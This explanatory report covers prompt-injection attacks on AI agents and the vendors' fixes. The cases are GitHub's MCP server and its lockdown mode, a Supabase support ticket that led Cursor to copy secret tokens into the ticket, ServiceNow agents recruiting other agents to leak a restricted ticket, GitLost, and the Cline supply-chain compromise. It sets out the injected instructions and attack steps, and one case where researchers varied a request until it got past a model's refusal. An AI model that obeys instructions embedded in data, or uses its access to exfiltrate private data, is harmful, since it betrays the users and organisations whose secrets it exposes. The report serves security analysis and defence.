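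Lockdown mode may leave a gap. Invariant's agent found the instructions while going through the repository's list of issues. GitHub's documentation gives seven kinds of request that lockdown mode affects, and all of them start from a particular issue or pull request. The seven don't include *list_issues*, the tool that returns many issues at once, even though attackers can control the contents of its results, according to the server's code documentation on pkg.go.dev. If no other requests are affected, an agent could still read a stranger's text by listing the issues.

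Lockdown mode can also hide many useful contributions. Before the feature existed, DevClass raised this objection to a similar filter that a user had proposed in May 2025, calling it "interesting but crude". Public projects accept issues from strangers because strangers find bugs. In its guidance for Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents on repository tasks, GitHub says maintainers can turn lockdown off for jobs such as issue triage (sorting and labelling incoming reports) if the workflow has other safety controls. The repository owner in Invariant's example was starting on much the same job, which an agent can't do if strangers' reports are hidden from it.

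As of the June 2026 version, users still have to turn lockdown mode on themselves. It is also of little use to people who read projects they don't maintain. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports a test on GitHub's repository for the server, using the token of someone who was not a collaborator there. The server blocked an outsider's issue, as expected, but it also blocked one by an author whom the tester believed to have push access. The tester's token did not allow the server to look up other people's permissions, so the check failed and the server returned nothing, which is the safer way to fail.

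Agentic Workflows has a more flexible filter. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes five levels of trust, from changes a maintainer has merged down to content from blocked users. Maintainers set the lowest level an agent may read. They can also approve a single issue with a label or an emoji reaction, so a person can check a stranger's report before the agent sees it. The filter doesn't yet control where private data may go, and GitHub Next states that the filter cannot prevent leaks across repositories. So an agent allowed to read a hostile issue could still carry out an attack like Invariant's, unless another safeguard stopped it.

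GitHub has since taken a step toward tracking private data as well. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which returns to Invariant's attack about a year later, describes an optional feature that Microsoft and GitHub developed together. The server labels its results, for instance marking an issue from a public repository as untrusted and a file from a private repository as private. The labels don't block anything by themselves, so the software that runs the agent has to keep track of them and refuse to post publicly once the agent has read both kinds of material. This supports Invariant's argument for a fix outside the server, since the server can report where text came from, but only the software around the agent can follow what happens to it afterwards.

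### The 2026 advisory

In June 2026 GitHub disclosed a bug in lockdown mode. It affected the server's HTTP mode, which GitHub (2026) had announced in January as a way for a company to run one shared server for many employees. Each request carries the employee's own token, which the server is supposed to use.

Lockdown mode decides whether an item is safe to show by querying GitHub about the repository and the author's access to it. According to the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, the server created a single object for these queries when the first user connected, then reused it, with that user's credentials, for everyone who connected later.

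Suppose Ana connects first and Ben second. When Ben's agent asks for an issue, the server runs the lockdown check with Ana's credentials. The advisory describes three consequences:

- Part of the check depends on who the current user is, and it treats Ben as Ana.
- The server judges whether a repository is private, and who has push access to it, from what Ana's token can see. If Ben can see a repository that Ana can't, the check may give the wrong answer and let an outsider's text through to Ben's model.
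- If Ana's token expires or she revokes it, the check fails for every user until someone restarts the server.

The bug was in the lockdown queries, and the advisory doesn't report that Ben could read Ana's private files. The proof of concept showed that two users received the same object, but it didn't show a hostile issue getting past the filter.

Like Hardy's compiler, the shared server acted for several parties and used the wrong one's authority. The compiler could not specify which authority the operating system should use, but GitHub's server received the correct token with every request and discarded it for these checks, so the flaw was an ordinary programming error that GitHub could fix with a patch. The advisory rates its severity as medium, at 6.0 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the affected versions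 as 0.22.0 up to, but not including, 1.1.2, which contains the fix. GitHub had reached version 1.4.0 by 17 June, more than a week before the entry appeared, so administrators who kept their servers up to date had the fix before the public learned of the bug.

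## How did a support ticket make a coding assistant copy secrets out of a Supabase database?

In mid-2025 General Analysis, an AI security company, showed that a customer could get secrets out of a company's database by filing a support ticket. The customer puts instructions for an AI model in the ticket. When a developer asks a coding assistant to show recent tickets, the assistant follows those instructions and copies a table of secret tokens into the ticket's thread, where the customer can see them. General Analysis set up the database for the demonstration, and no real customer lost data.

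### Three parties and three roles

Supabase hosts databases for people who build websites and apps. The databases run on PostgreSQL, which runs every query under a role that determines what the query may read or change. The demonstration used a customer-support application. According to Tansive, an open-source project for running agents, the application's database had a table of tickets, a table of the messages in them, and a table called *integration_tokens* that held access keys.

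Three parties used this database. *When AI Has Root*, a blog post by Pomerium, which sells access controls for MCP servers, lists their rights as follows.

| Party | Database role | Tickets and messages | *integration_tokens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | *anon* | create their own and see the replies | no access |
| Support worker | *support* | read and reply | no access |
| Developer's assistant | *service_role* | read and change all | read and change all |

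The assistant was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude model. It reached the database through Supabase's MCP server. The support worker, who took no part in the attack, handled tickets under the *support* role, which had no access to the tokens. The developer's assistant only had to display a ticket, but it did so under a role that could read and change everything.

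### From the ticket to the tokens

The researchers posed as an ordinary customer and opened a support ticket, addressing part of the message to Claude in Cursor. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the main request, which was to read the *integration_tokens* table and add all its contents to the ticket as a new message. The researchers also told the application's support bot to ignore this part, and they ended the message with a harmless question for the bot. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, the human support worker never saw the instructions and could not have carried them out anyway.

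The developer then asked Cursor for the latest open ticket. In Pomerium's account, the assistant loaded the database schema (the list of tables and their columns) and fetched the newest ticket's messages, which put the attacker's text into the model's input. The model wrote two more queries. One read every row of *integration_tokens*, and the other inserted those rows into the ticket's thread. When the customer refreshed the ticket page, the tokens appeared in plain text.

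Reading *integration_tokens* meets the earlier definition of an exploit, and the agent did not need to read it to show a ticket. Inserting the message is less clearly an exploit, because customers could already add messages to their own tickets, though this one appeared as a reply from support. Like the pull request in Invariant's demonstration, the insertion was a permitted write that exposed private data the agent had read.

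The leak was less public than the one on GitHub, because only the customer and support staff could read the ticket thread, while anyone can read a pull request on a public repository. But it was more serious, because the attacker could use the access tokens to log in to other services without the agent. Support staff, whose database permissions had kept them from reading the tokens, could now read them too.

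General Analysis had built the database, so it knew which table to name in its message. A real customer would rarely know the table's name. But Supabase's server has a tool that lists every table, and the assistant had already loaded the schema, so a vaguer request might have been enough, as it was on GitHub. The published example doesn't test this.

Cursor, like Claude Desktop, normally asks the user to approve each tool call, so this developer could also have stopped the attack. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) warns that people get tired of these prompts and that part of a call may be off the screen.

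Supabase has not disputed that the attack worked. In July 2025 an engineer who works on its MCP server wrote in an online discussion that the published attacks had stopped working a few weeks earlier, after the company began wrapping query results in warnings to the model. This is better confirmation than the many blog posts that retold General Analysis' account, because Supabase had the most reason to deny that the attack worked.

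### Why row-level security did not help

Row-level security is a PostgreSQL feature that attaches rules to a table. For example, a rule might let customers read only the messages in their own tickets. If a customer's program then requests every message in the table, the database adds the rule to the query as a condition and returns only that customer's messages. Because the database does the filtering, a bug in the program can't expose the other rows.

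Some programs need access to all the data, such as one that produces a monthly report on all tickets. Supabase provides these programs with a role called *service_role*, which is exempt from the rules. Pomerium quotes Supabase's warning that nobody should use a service key in a browser or expose it to customers, since whoever holds the key can read the whole database. The developer in the demonstration followed the letter of that warning. The customer never obtained the key, but the customer's words reached a program that was using it.

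PostgreSQL checked the role running the query for *integration_tokens*, found that the role was exempt, and returned every row. The same query from the customer would have returned nothing. As with Hardy's compiler, the access check worked correctly.

Running the assistant under a role subject to row-level security would have helped only in part. If it had run as *support*, the database would have stopped it from reading *integration_tokens*. But support staff need to read every customer's tickets, so an attacker could still have injected a message telling the assistant to copy another customer's correspondence into the attacker's thread. The database would have allowed this, because row-level security checks who is running a query and has no information about whose text prompted it. To prevent that, the assistant would have to run under the attacking customer's own role, but then it couldn't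 list recent tickets from anyone else.

### Supabase's reply

In a September 2025 post, Supabase rejected some of the criticism but accepted the main point, that anyone who connects an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak. It attributed this risk to the way language models use tools and said the problem is not specific to MCP. Three other claims in the post need a closer look.

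The first is that MCP does not "bypass" row-level security, which remains "fully enforced". This is correct as a description of PostgreSQL. The MCP server didn't switch the rules off or exploit a flaw in them, and they still applied to every role that was subject to them. But General Analysis had said, also correctly, that *service_role* bypasses the rules, and according to Pomerium, Supabase's own documentation describes service keys the same way. The post's next sentence says as much, acknowledging that an MCP server may operate at a higher privilege and did so in this case. Even careful rules for *integration_tokens* would not have protected the table here, so "fully enforced" is misleading to a developer who wants to know whether such rules would have helped.

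Supabase also said that nobody had reported a customer suffering a data leak through MCP. That could correct readers who took the headline to mean a real leak, but it doesn't dispute the finding, because General Analysis staged its attack and had not claimed that any customer was affected. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a victim might not notice the attack. The queries come from the developer's own assistant under its usual role, and the tokens end up in a ticket that the developer may never open again. *Systematization of Knowledge* considers the attack detectable, since no normal support task reads *integration_tokens*, but someone would have to log the queries and review them.

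The third claim, about the remedy, is that developers should never connect agents directly to production data, the live database that real customers use. A separate development database with invented records holds little worth stealing, and outsiders usually can't write to it. But the same Supabase post says that "vibe coders", people who build software mostly by instructing an AI, don't keep separate databases and develop on the live one. They are the people most exposed, and by Supabase's own account they don't work the way it advises. The advice also rules out the task in the demonstration, because real support tickets are production data and an assistant can't go through them on a database of invented records.

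Under a heading acknowledging a mistake, the post says that Supabase's own defences, warnings around query results and experiments with a classifier, had reduced the risk but not removed it.

### "Entire SQL database"

General Analysis wrote in its headline that Supabase MCP could leak "your entire SQL database". Its demonstration leaked one table, but the headline is fair about access, because *service_role* could read every table and the database would have handled a request for any other table the same way. The headline even understates the access in one respect, since the MCP server can reach every project in the account unless the developer restricts it to one.

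The headline's prediction comes true only under several conditions. The developer must have connected the assistant with write access and must let its calls through, the database must contain text from strangers, and the attacker must be able to see some table that the assistant can write to. A large database would not fit in a model's input or in one ticket message, so copying all of it would take many queries, each of which is another chance for someone to notice. Willison, who used the same headline, noted that Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only setting, but he also asked the company to be much more explicit about prompt injection.

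General Analysis put less blame on Supabase's product when it discussed the causes than the headline suggests. In the July discussion, a co-founder wrote that the vulnerability was technically not the responsibility of Supabase's MCP server. He attributed it to untrusted text in the agent's input, models that can't tell instructions from data, and an assistant with too much access. The chief executive added that Supabase's fixes would not work because security had to sit above the MCP layer. General Analysis was developing protective software of that kind, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion, much as Invariant did. Still, by September Supabase was recommending a design that separates untrusted text from the model that controls the tools, and the two companies had few substantive disagreements left.

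They did disagree about how General Analysis had gone public. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately first, so that the vendor can fix it before attackers learn of it. The Supabase engineer wrote in July that General Analysis had neither followed the company's disclosure process nor responded to its messages. The co-founder and the chief executive both replied in that discussion, but they wrote about the causes and did not address the complaint. Other participants defended General Analysis. One objected that Supabase accepted reports only through HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, whose terms he considered onerous. Another doubted that private notice mattered when the fix was more warnings to the model and more documentation.

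That last argument is partly persuasive, since there was no bug to patch. But advance notice would have given Supabase time to change its instructions and alert users before the method was public. Only one side's account of the messages is available, so it isn't clear who failed to contact whom. Supabase's September post doesn't repeat the complaint.

### What Supabase changed

When General Analysis published its attack, Supabase already offered two restrictions. Read-only mode runs queries as a database user that cannot write, which would have stopped the assistant from writing to the ticket thread. Project scoping limits the server to one project, but it would not have stopped the assistant from reading *integration_tokens*, which was in the same project as the tickets.

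The September post listed a third restriction, feature groups, which let a developer choose the sets of tools an agent receives. For example, a developer can leave out the deployment tools if an agent never deploys code. In the demonstration, though, the assistant both read and wrote data through ordinary queries in SQL, the standard language for working with databases. A single tool, *execute_sql*, runs these queries, and it belongs to the database group, which the assistant needed to show the ticket.

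Developers still have to choose these restrictions. In July 2026 Supabase's instructions for the server recommended both read-only mode and project scoping, but a developer who used the plain server address got neither. The sample settings have arguably become looser. The documentation Willison quoted in 2025 showed a configuration with both restrictions already on. In November 2026 the sample address in Supabase's setup guide included nine feature groups but neither restriction, and the developer had to select the restrictions in a panel. A notice beside it warned that all projects would be accessible unless the developer selected one.

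Since the demonstration, Supabase has also started hosting the server itself. Developers now connect by logging in through a browser with OAuth, a standard way to grant a program access without giving it a password or a manually created token. Like GitHub's new login method, this helps protect against token theft but doesn't narrow what the agent can do once the developer has approved the connection.

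A change in October 2026 lets developers limit what an agent's token can access. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026), a report from a trade news site, explains that developers who connected an agent with a token previously had to use one with full access to the account. They can now issue a token for selected projects, with separate read or read-write permission for capabilities such as the database, login system or file storage. The MCP server checks these permissions on every tool call, and queries run read-only unless the token allows database writes. In September 2025 Supabase had promised permissions for particular data as well as particular tools. But as Firerun describes them, the new tokens' database permissions apply to the whole database, so a developer can't use one to give an agent access to the *support_tickets* table but not *integration_tokens*.

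By November 2026 Supabase had also added a confirmation prompt to the server, separate from Cursor's own approval step, for SQL that it detects as destructive. General Analysis' attack would probably not have triggered it, because the first query only read data and the second only added a row. Even a destructive query runs without confirmation if the developer's software can't display the prompt or the developer has chosen to skip it. Supabase calls the feature a guardrail and says that some programs answer such prompts automatically.

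Notebooks, saved collections of queries that an agent can run, have a stricter rule. The server requires the developer's approval before running any notebook query that does more than read, and if the developer's software can't display the request, the server rejects the query. A similar rule for *execute_sql* would have required approval before the assistant inserted anything into the ticket thread. It would also interrupt developers who use the assistant to build an application, since that work consists largely of database changes.

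Supabase now has a way to apply row-level security to agents used by an application's customers. *Give your Supabase app its own MCP server* (Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher, 2026) describes how developers can offer their application's functions to those agents. Each tool call runs as the signed-in customer, without a service key, so the rules that limit the customer in the application also limit the agent. A hostile message may still direct the agent to private data that the customer can reach, but the agent can't reach another customer's rows. The MCP server for developers is a separate product that still runs with the developer's permissions, which is why Supabase tells developers not to give it to customers.

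Supabase has made its documentation on prompt injection as explicit as Willison wanted. By May 2026 its setup guide gave a hostile support ticket, much like General Analysis', as the main example of the danger. The guide also described the server as a tool for development and testing only, and told developers not to connect it to production. By November Supabase had softened that advice. Developers could connect to a production project when a task required it, with project scoping, read-only mode and as narrow a query as possible. The guide now also included instructions for agents that monitor a database unattended. Because nobody is present to approve each call, Supabase advises developers to approve only read-only tools in advance.

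## How did a ServiceNow ticket make an administrator's agents disclose a restricted record?

In the third demonstration, published in November 2025, Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security company AppOmni, showed that someone who could only file tickets in ServiceNow could obtain the text of a ticket they had no right to read. The attacker writes instructions in a ticket of their own, and an administrator asks an agent to categorise it. That agent can't carry out the attack alone, so it calls on a second agent, which can edit records and copies the restricted text into the attacker's ticket. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, lists the finding as risk research rather than an incident.

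### The test

ServiceNow uses access control lists (ACLs) to determine which users can read or change each record. Its AI agents are part of a product called Now Assist.

Costello created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. He also deployed several agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could open, so this user couldn't instruct them directly. Two of the agents came ready-made from ServiceNow. The first, for categorising incidents, reads and summarises tickets. The second, Record Management, can read, create and update records in any table derived from the platform's general task table, including the one for incident tickets.

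As the low-privileged user, Costello filed ticket INC0000002. In its description, he instructed any agent reading it to fetch the description of INC0000001 and copy it into INC0000002 before continuing its work. An agent that couldn't do this itself could look for others that could. The ACLs prevented the user from opening INC0000001, but the administrator could read it.

When the administrator set the first agent to work on the new ticket, the agents followed the instructions. The attacker owned INC0000002 and only had to open it to read what the agents had copied there. Costello knew which ticket to ask for. A real attacker could guess a ticket number, since they run in sequence, but might not know which ticket was worth reading.

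In further tests, Costello used more complex prompts to make an agent assign roles to the attacker's account, including the admin role. On a system set up to send email, he could also have the contents of records sent to an outside address. The role assignment is more serious because an attacker who becomes an administrator no longer needs the agent.

AppOmni describes these further tests only briefly and gives no success rate for any of its attacks. Its description of Record Management doesn't explain the role assignment, because a user's role is not a task. But in a later post on a flaw called BodySnatcher, AppOmni reports that the agent could create records in any table, and shows it assigning the admin role. That makes the earlier claim more credible, though the attacker in the later case got in by a different route.

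### How one agent finds another

AppOmni calls the attack second-order prompt injection because the instructions are stored in a record that an agent later reads. The attacks on GitHub and Supabase also used stored text, but only this one used agent discovery, a feature that lets a Now Assist agent get help from another agent even if no developer has put the two in the same workflow.

In the background, the AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and assigns them tasks. When the engine needs an agent for a task, another component, the Orchestrator, searches for the most suitable one. In Costello's test, the planted text created a new task, editing a ticket, but the categorising agent had no tool for that. The Orchestrator could find the Record Management agent, and the engine could pass the task to it.

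Discovery depends on three settings, all of which ServiceNow had enabled by default:

- The language model must support discovery. Both models that customers could choose for these conversations, ServiceNow's Now LLM and Azure OpenAI, did.
- The agents must be on the same team. ServiceNow automatically put agents in one team when a customer deployed them to the same virtual agent, such as its standard chat assistant.
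- The helper must be marked as discoverable, which happened when someone published it.

An administrator who published a harmless agent and a record-editing agent to the same channel had therefore connected them, perhaps unknowingly. AppOmni recommends separating agents into small teams.

Costello also says that these attacks succeed only when tools run without asking a person first. It is less clear that this was a default. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025) lists a setting that makes whole workflows autonomous, which is off by default. When AppOmni investigated BodySnatcher, Record Management's tool for creating records was in supervised mode, which requires confirmation. If its tool for updating records came in the same mode, Costello must have changed it. The three defaults explain how the first agent could recruit the second, but perhaps not how the second could edit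 the ticket unsupervised. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* presents the default setup as the condition for the attack, without mentioning that it may not have been enough.

### More tools, the same rights

Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explains that Now Assist agents run by default as a "Dynamic user", with the permissions of whoever invokes them. In Costello's test, the administrator started the task, so both agents had the administrator's permissions. The categorising agent could therefore already read INC0000001, but it called on a second agent because it had no tool for writing the text into another ticket.

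An agent can perform an action only if it has a tool for it and the administrator's session allows it. Alone, the first agent is limited to what its own tools can do. With the helper, it can also use the helper's tools to carry out other actions that the session allows. The session's permissions stay the same.

Costello tested only the bottom-right case in this table. The others follow from the default rule and the tools he describes.

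| Who starts the task | Categorising agent alone | With Record Management's help |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | can't read INC0000001 | still can't read it |
| The administrator | can read it but can't copy it into a ticket | can read it and copy it into the attacker's ticket |

The authority therefore came from the administrator, just as it came from the repository owner's token on GitHub. The exploit was reading INC0000001, which was not needed to categorise a different ticket. The helper then leaked the record by writing its text where the attacker could see it.

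Press accounts differ on this point. TechRadar describes a malicious first agent that instructs a second one "with higher privileges". In its example, a low-privileged triage agent asks a higher-privileged retrieval agent for a customer's file, and the retrieval agent sends the file to an outside address. This example isn't in AppOmni's report, and it would lead a reader to the wrong remedy, such as checking whether the first agent has enough rights to make the request. The first agent in Costello's test would have passed that check, because both agents were acting for the administrator.

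AppOmni's own wording may have encouraged the misunderstanding. In its conclusion, AppOmni warns about "offloading tasks from low-privileged agents to more powerful ones", although it explains earlier that the rights come from the user. The Hacker News calls the second agent "more potent", which could mean only that it has better tools, and quotes AppOmni's explanation of whose privileges apply. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* correctly describes the difference in privilege as one between the user who plants the text and the user whose agents process it.

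TechRadar's description would be right in one configuration, where an administrator has set an agent to run as an "AI user", a fixed account with its own roles. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* (2026), this can give the agent elevated access. If a helper runs as an AI user with credential *c′*, recruiting it adds the actions in T(h) ∩ R(c′), which may include some that the person who started the task could not perform. Costello's published test used the administrator's rights instead.

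### What it meant that protection was on

AppOmni emphasizes that ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout the test. The protection is part of Now Assist Guardian, which monitors the inputs and outputs of the platform's AI features. But according to ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2025), Guardian detected and logged attempts, and blocking them was optional. AppOmni's statement therefore doesn't establish whether blocking was on.

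The result is still useful to customers, who might reasonably have assumed that a feature called protection would stop an attack. But it isn't good evidence of how well the detector works, because Guardian may have missed the planted instructions, or it may have recognised them, logged them and let the agents continue.

### ServiceNow's answer and AppOmni's product

When Costello contacted ServiceNow, its security staff told him the behaviour was intended, and the company updated its documentation to explain the settings. Costello largely agreed, telling The Hacker News that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" and calling it the expected result of certain default options.

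ServiceNow's answer is accurate for each component. The Orchestrator is supposed to find helpers, and agents are supposed to run with the rights of the person using them. But together the components let an excluded user read INC0000001, which a customer who sets an ACL on the ticket does not intend. ServiceNow updated its documentation, which left customers to find and change the settings. AppOmni says most users, and even platform administrators, don't realise that the components behind discovery exist.

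AppOmni also had a commercial interest in the finding. On 19 November 2025, the day it published the research, it launched AgentGuard, a product for detecting and stopping prompt injection in Now Assist (AppOmni, 2025). Costello built AgentGuard and promotes it repeatedly in his post. He told The Hacker News that organizations that don't closely examine their Now Assist configurations are "likely already at risk". That claim is broader than his test supports, because the attack also needs tools that run without approval and an agent that reads text from someone less trusted. However, most of his advice relies on ServiceNow's own settings rather than an AppOmni product, and ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour even though it had reason to dispute it.

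### What has changed in Now Assist

TechRadar reported that ServiceNow would change only its documentation. But within months the company had changed several relevant parts of Now Assist. It presented the changes as general security improvements, and they may have been in development before Costello's post.

The most relevant is role masking, which arrived in December 2025. An administrator lists the roles that an agent may use, and the agent then runs only with the listed roles that the person who invoked it also holds. If an administrator starts an agent whose list contains only a service-desk role, the agent can't assign the admin role, because the service-desk role doesn't include that right. But the agent could still copy a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket if the service-desk role allows it to read the first and edit the second.

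Chen describes role masking as a required step in configuring an agent, but it also depends on a system property. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* (2026) warns that agents inherit all of the user's roles unless that property is set to true. Role masking doesn't apply to agents that run as AI users.

Role masking can also give two agents working for the same administrator different rights, whereas in Costello's test they had the same ones. According to ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026), when a workflow calls an agent, the workflow's list removes some of the user's roles, the agent's list can remove more, and a skill (a packaged AI function) that the agent uses as a tool can have a list that removes still more. The agent therefore can't regain a role that the workflow has lost, unless it runs as an AI user. This sequence doesn't cover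 an agent that recruits another through discovery. If ServiceNow applies the recruited agent's list to the administrator's full set of roles, an agent with few roles could get one with more to do what it no longer can. Recruitment would then add rights as well as tools, though never more rights than the administrator has.

ServiceNow has also strengthened Guardian. According to ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2026), Guardian now blocks detected attacks by default as well as logging them. Detection is on by default for all skills except Platform skills and skills that customers build. The standard threshold catches clear or moderate attempts. It is hard to predict whether Guardian would catch Costello's ticket, because he worded the instructions as a step in the agent's normal job.

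ServiceNow's *Combined Now Assist AI Agents release notes* describe a third change: newly activated systems deny access to agents and workflows by default, where earlier releases allowed it. This makes it harder for ordinary users to start agents they weren't meant to have. It would have made little difference in Costello's test, because an authorised administrator started the agent, and ServiceNow's ACLs on agents control who may invoke them but don't limit what they do afterwards.

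ServiceNow still lets agents call on each other. The release that introduced role masking also added a new orchestrator prompt with a "Route" mode for agents that need another agent's help, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* (2025). In early 2026 the company announced a line of agents that complete whole jobs without supervision, starting with basic service-desk requests. Agents on a service desk routinely read text from people with fewer rights than the staff they work for. In TechTarget's *ServiceNow touts AI governance for its Autonomous Workforce*, ServiceNow says it is "building governance first", with controls that pass difficult cases to a person.

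### BodySnatcher

In October 2025, before AppOmni published the ticket test, Costello reported a different flaw to ServiceNow. AppOmni calls it BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). It let an outsider with no ServiceNow account use an existing administrator's email address to become an administrator on a customer's system.

The attack began with connections that ServiceNow had added so that outside AI agents could communicate with its own. It worked as follows:

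1. The connections used the same secret on every customer's system. Anyone who knew it could send messages to any system where they were active.
2. ServiceNow matched the sender to an account by email address alone. If the attacker supplied an administrator's address, the system treated the messages as that administrator's.
3. Costello directed a message to an internal routine that starts agents, and chose Record Management. He asked it to create a new user and give that user the admin role.
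4. The agent asked for confirmation before each change. Its replies went to an address Costello couldn't see, so he waited a few seconds each time and sent an approval.
5. He reset the new account's password and logged in as an administrator.

The impersonation flaw was much less useful without the agent. Costello might have tricked support staff by messaging them in an administrator's name, but he would not have received their replies. The Record Management agent let him control the system through one-way messages. Supervised mode didn't help, because the approval it required was from the administrator he was impersonating.

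BodySnatcher's result resembles the role assignment in the ticket test, but the cause is different. In the ticket test, ServiceNow correctly identified the administrator, the attacker and the agents, but the agents followed instructions in a record they were supposed to treat as data. In BodySnatcher, ServiceNow misidentified the sender before the agent did anything. Costello's messages arrived as the user's own request, so a model that ignored every instruction in a record would still have obeyed them.

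ServiceNow could therefore fix BodySnatcher in a way it could not fix the ticket attack. It had a fix in place on 30 October, a week after the report, and according to CyberScoop found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before then. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and classifies the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges, which fits the agent's part in the attack better than the faulty identification that began it.

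ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the Record Management agent from customers' systems. That agent was also the helper in the ticket test, so the company had probably withdrawn it from most hosted systems before AppOmni published that test. Customers can still build equally capable agents. AppOmni's main recommendation after BodySnatcher is to require a second login factor when a connection links an outside user to an account. That would have stopped the impersonation but not the ticket attack, in which the administrator had logged in properly.

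## Has the same failure appeared since, and have attackers used it?

The same failure appeared again in July 2026, when researchers at the security company Noma tricked an automated agent on GitHub into publishing part of a private repository. By then an attacker had probably used it too. In February 2026 someone released an unauthorized version of Cline, an AI coding assistant, and security researchers trace that compromise to instructions in the title of a GitHub issue. In both cases the agent ran as part of an automated workflow and used the workflow's access instead of a user's.

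### GitLost

GitHub's Agentic Workflows can start an agent when something happens in a repository, such as someone opening an issue. A team describes the agent's job in plain English, and GitHub Actions, the site's automation system, runs the agent. Levi's *GitLost*, which Noma published on 6 July 2026, describes an attack on a workflow that started whenever an issue was assigned to someone. The agent read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

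The researchers filed an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. In one item, they asked what a private repository's README contained. Once the issue had an assignee, the agent fetched the READMEs of the public repository and of a private one called *testlocal*, then posted both in a public comment. Noma published the issue and a record of the workflow run. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma owned all the repositories, so no real organization lost data.

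The exploit was reading *testlocal*, which the workflow's credential allowed and the attacker's own access did not. Anyone with a GitHub account can normally comment on a public issue, so the comment was within the attacker's rights, like the pull request in Invariant's demonstration. But the attacker seems to have named the private repository, while Invariant's agent found the private repositories by itself. A real outsider would have had to learn or guess the name.

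GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* says that by default the agent's GitHub tools can read only the current repository and public ones. A team must authorize access to other private repositories, so somebody had given the workflow Levi describes more access than the default. Levi therefore goes too far when he writes that an attacker needed only to open an issue in a public repository of an organization that uses Agentic Workflows, and wait. He acknowledges in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* that teams have reasons to grant wider access, since an agent may need context from several repositories. He calls the agent "a credentialed actor" with access that the attacker lacks.

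GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published in March, had warned that a prompt-injected agent could leak secrets this way, through public issues, pull requests and comments. GitHub's first mitigation was to run the agent in an isolated container with a firewall between it and the internet. But a firewall doesn't stop a leak through a GitHub comment that the workflow is supposed to post. The model also had a safeguard and refused the request when the researchers made it by itself, so they tried variations until one got past the safeguard.

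Noma reported the problem before publishing and proposed adding a warning to GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories. At first GitHub did not add the warning or answer questions from the press, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. GitHub later updated its documentation, but Callahan (2026), in *GitLost*, reports no CVE, security advisory or public statement. Noma considers the design flaw still present, according to *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a newsletter from Kiteworks, which sells data-security software.

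GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on its free and paid plans on 28 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). Agents have read-only access by default, and separate jobs with their own permissions make any changes. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) cautions that these protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so they depend on how a team configures each workflow. A read-only default would not have prevented GitLost, because the agent only had to read a private file and post a comment it was allowed to post.

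Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, found no confirmed use of GitLost by attackers as of early September.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. In December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow that used Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming issues. The workflow ran whenever any GitHub user opened an issue. It inserted the issue's title into the model's prompt (Willison, *Clinejection*, 2026), so a stranger's words reached the model in the same prompt as Cline's own instructions. The agent could also run shell commands and write and edit files, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*.

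The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that an issue title could make the agent run commands. He told Cline on 1 January 2026, according to the newsletter article *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, and published his findings on 9 February. On 17 February an unknown party released version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. The release, which stayed up for about eight hours, contained a script that silently installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

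Khan did not carry out the attack. In a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he says he tested his method on a copy of Cline's repository. According to the newsletter, the attacker found Khan's publicly visible test code before Khan's announcement. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation to eight days after the announcement. Both accounts could be right if the attacker stole the publishing token early and used it later.

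Only part of the attack involved a confused deputy. Snyk says the attack combined prompt injection, cache poisoning and weaknesses in how credentials were set up, which suggests the following sequence.

| Step | Rights used | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Open an issue with instructions in the title | attacker's own | none |
| Run commands on the workflow's machine | triage workflow's | confused deputy |
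| Put altered files in the build cache | triage workflow's | cache poisoning |
| Obtain the npm publishing token | release process's | credential theft |
| Publish version 2.3.0 | stolen token's | use of a stolen credential |
| Install OpenClaw | each developer's | malicious package |

A build cache holds files that automated jobs reuse to save time. If a job with few rights can change a file that a release job later runs, the altered file runs with the release job's rights. The triage agent therefore didn't need to hold the publishing token. The injected instructions gave the attacker access to Cline's build system, and familiar techniques could then be used to get the token. Once the attacker had it, they no longer needed the agent, and Cline could have stopped further releases by revoking the token.

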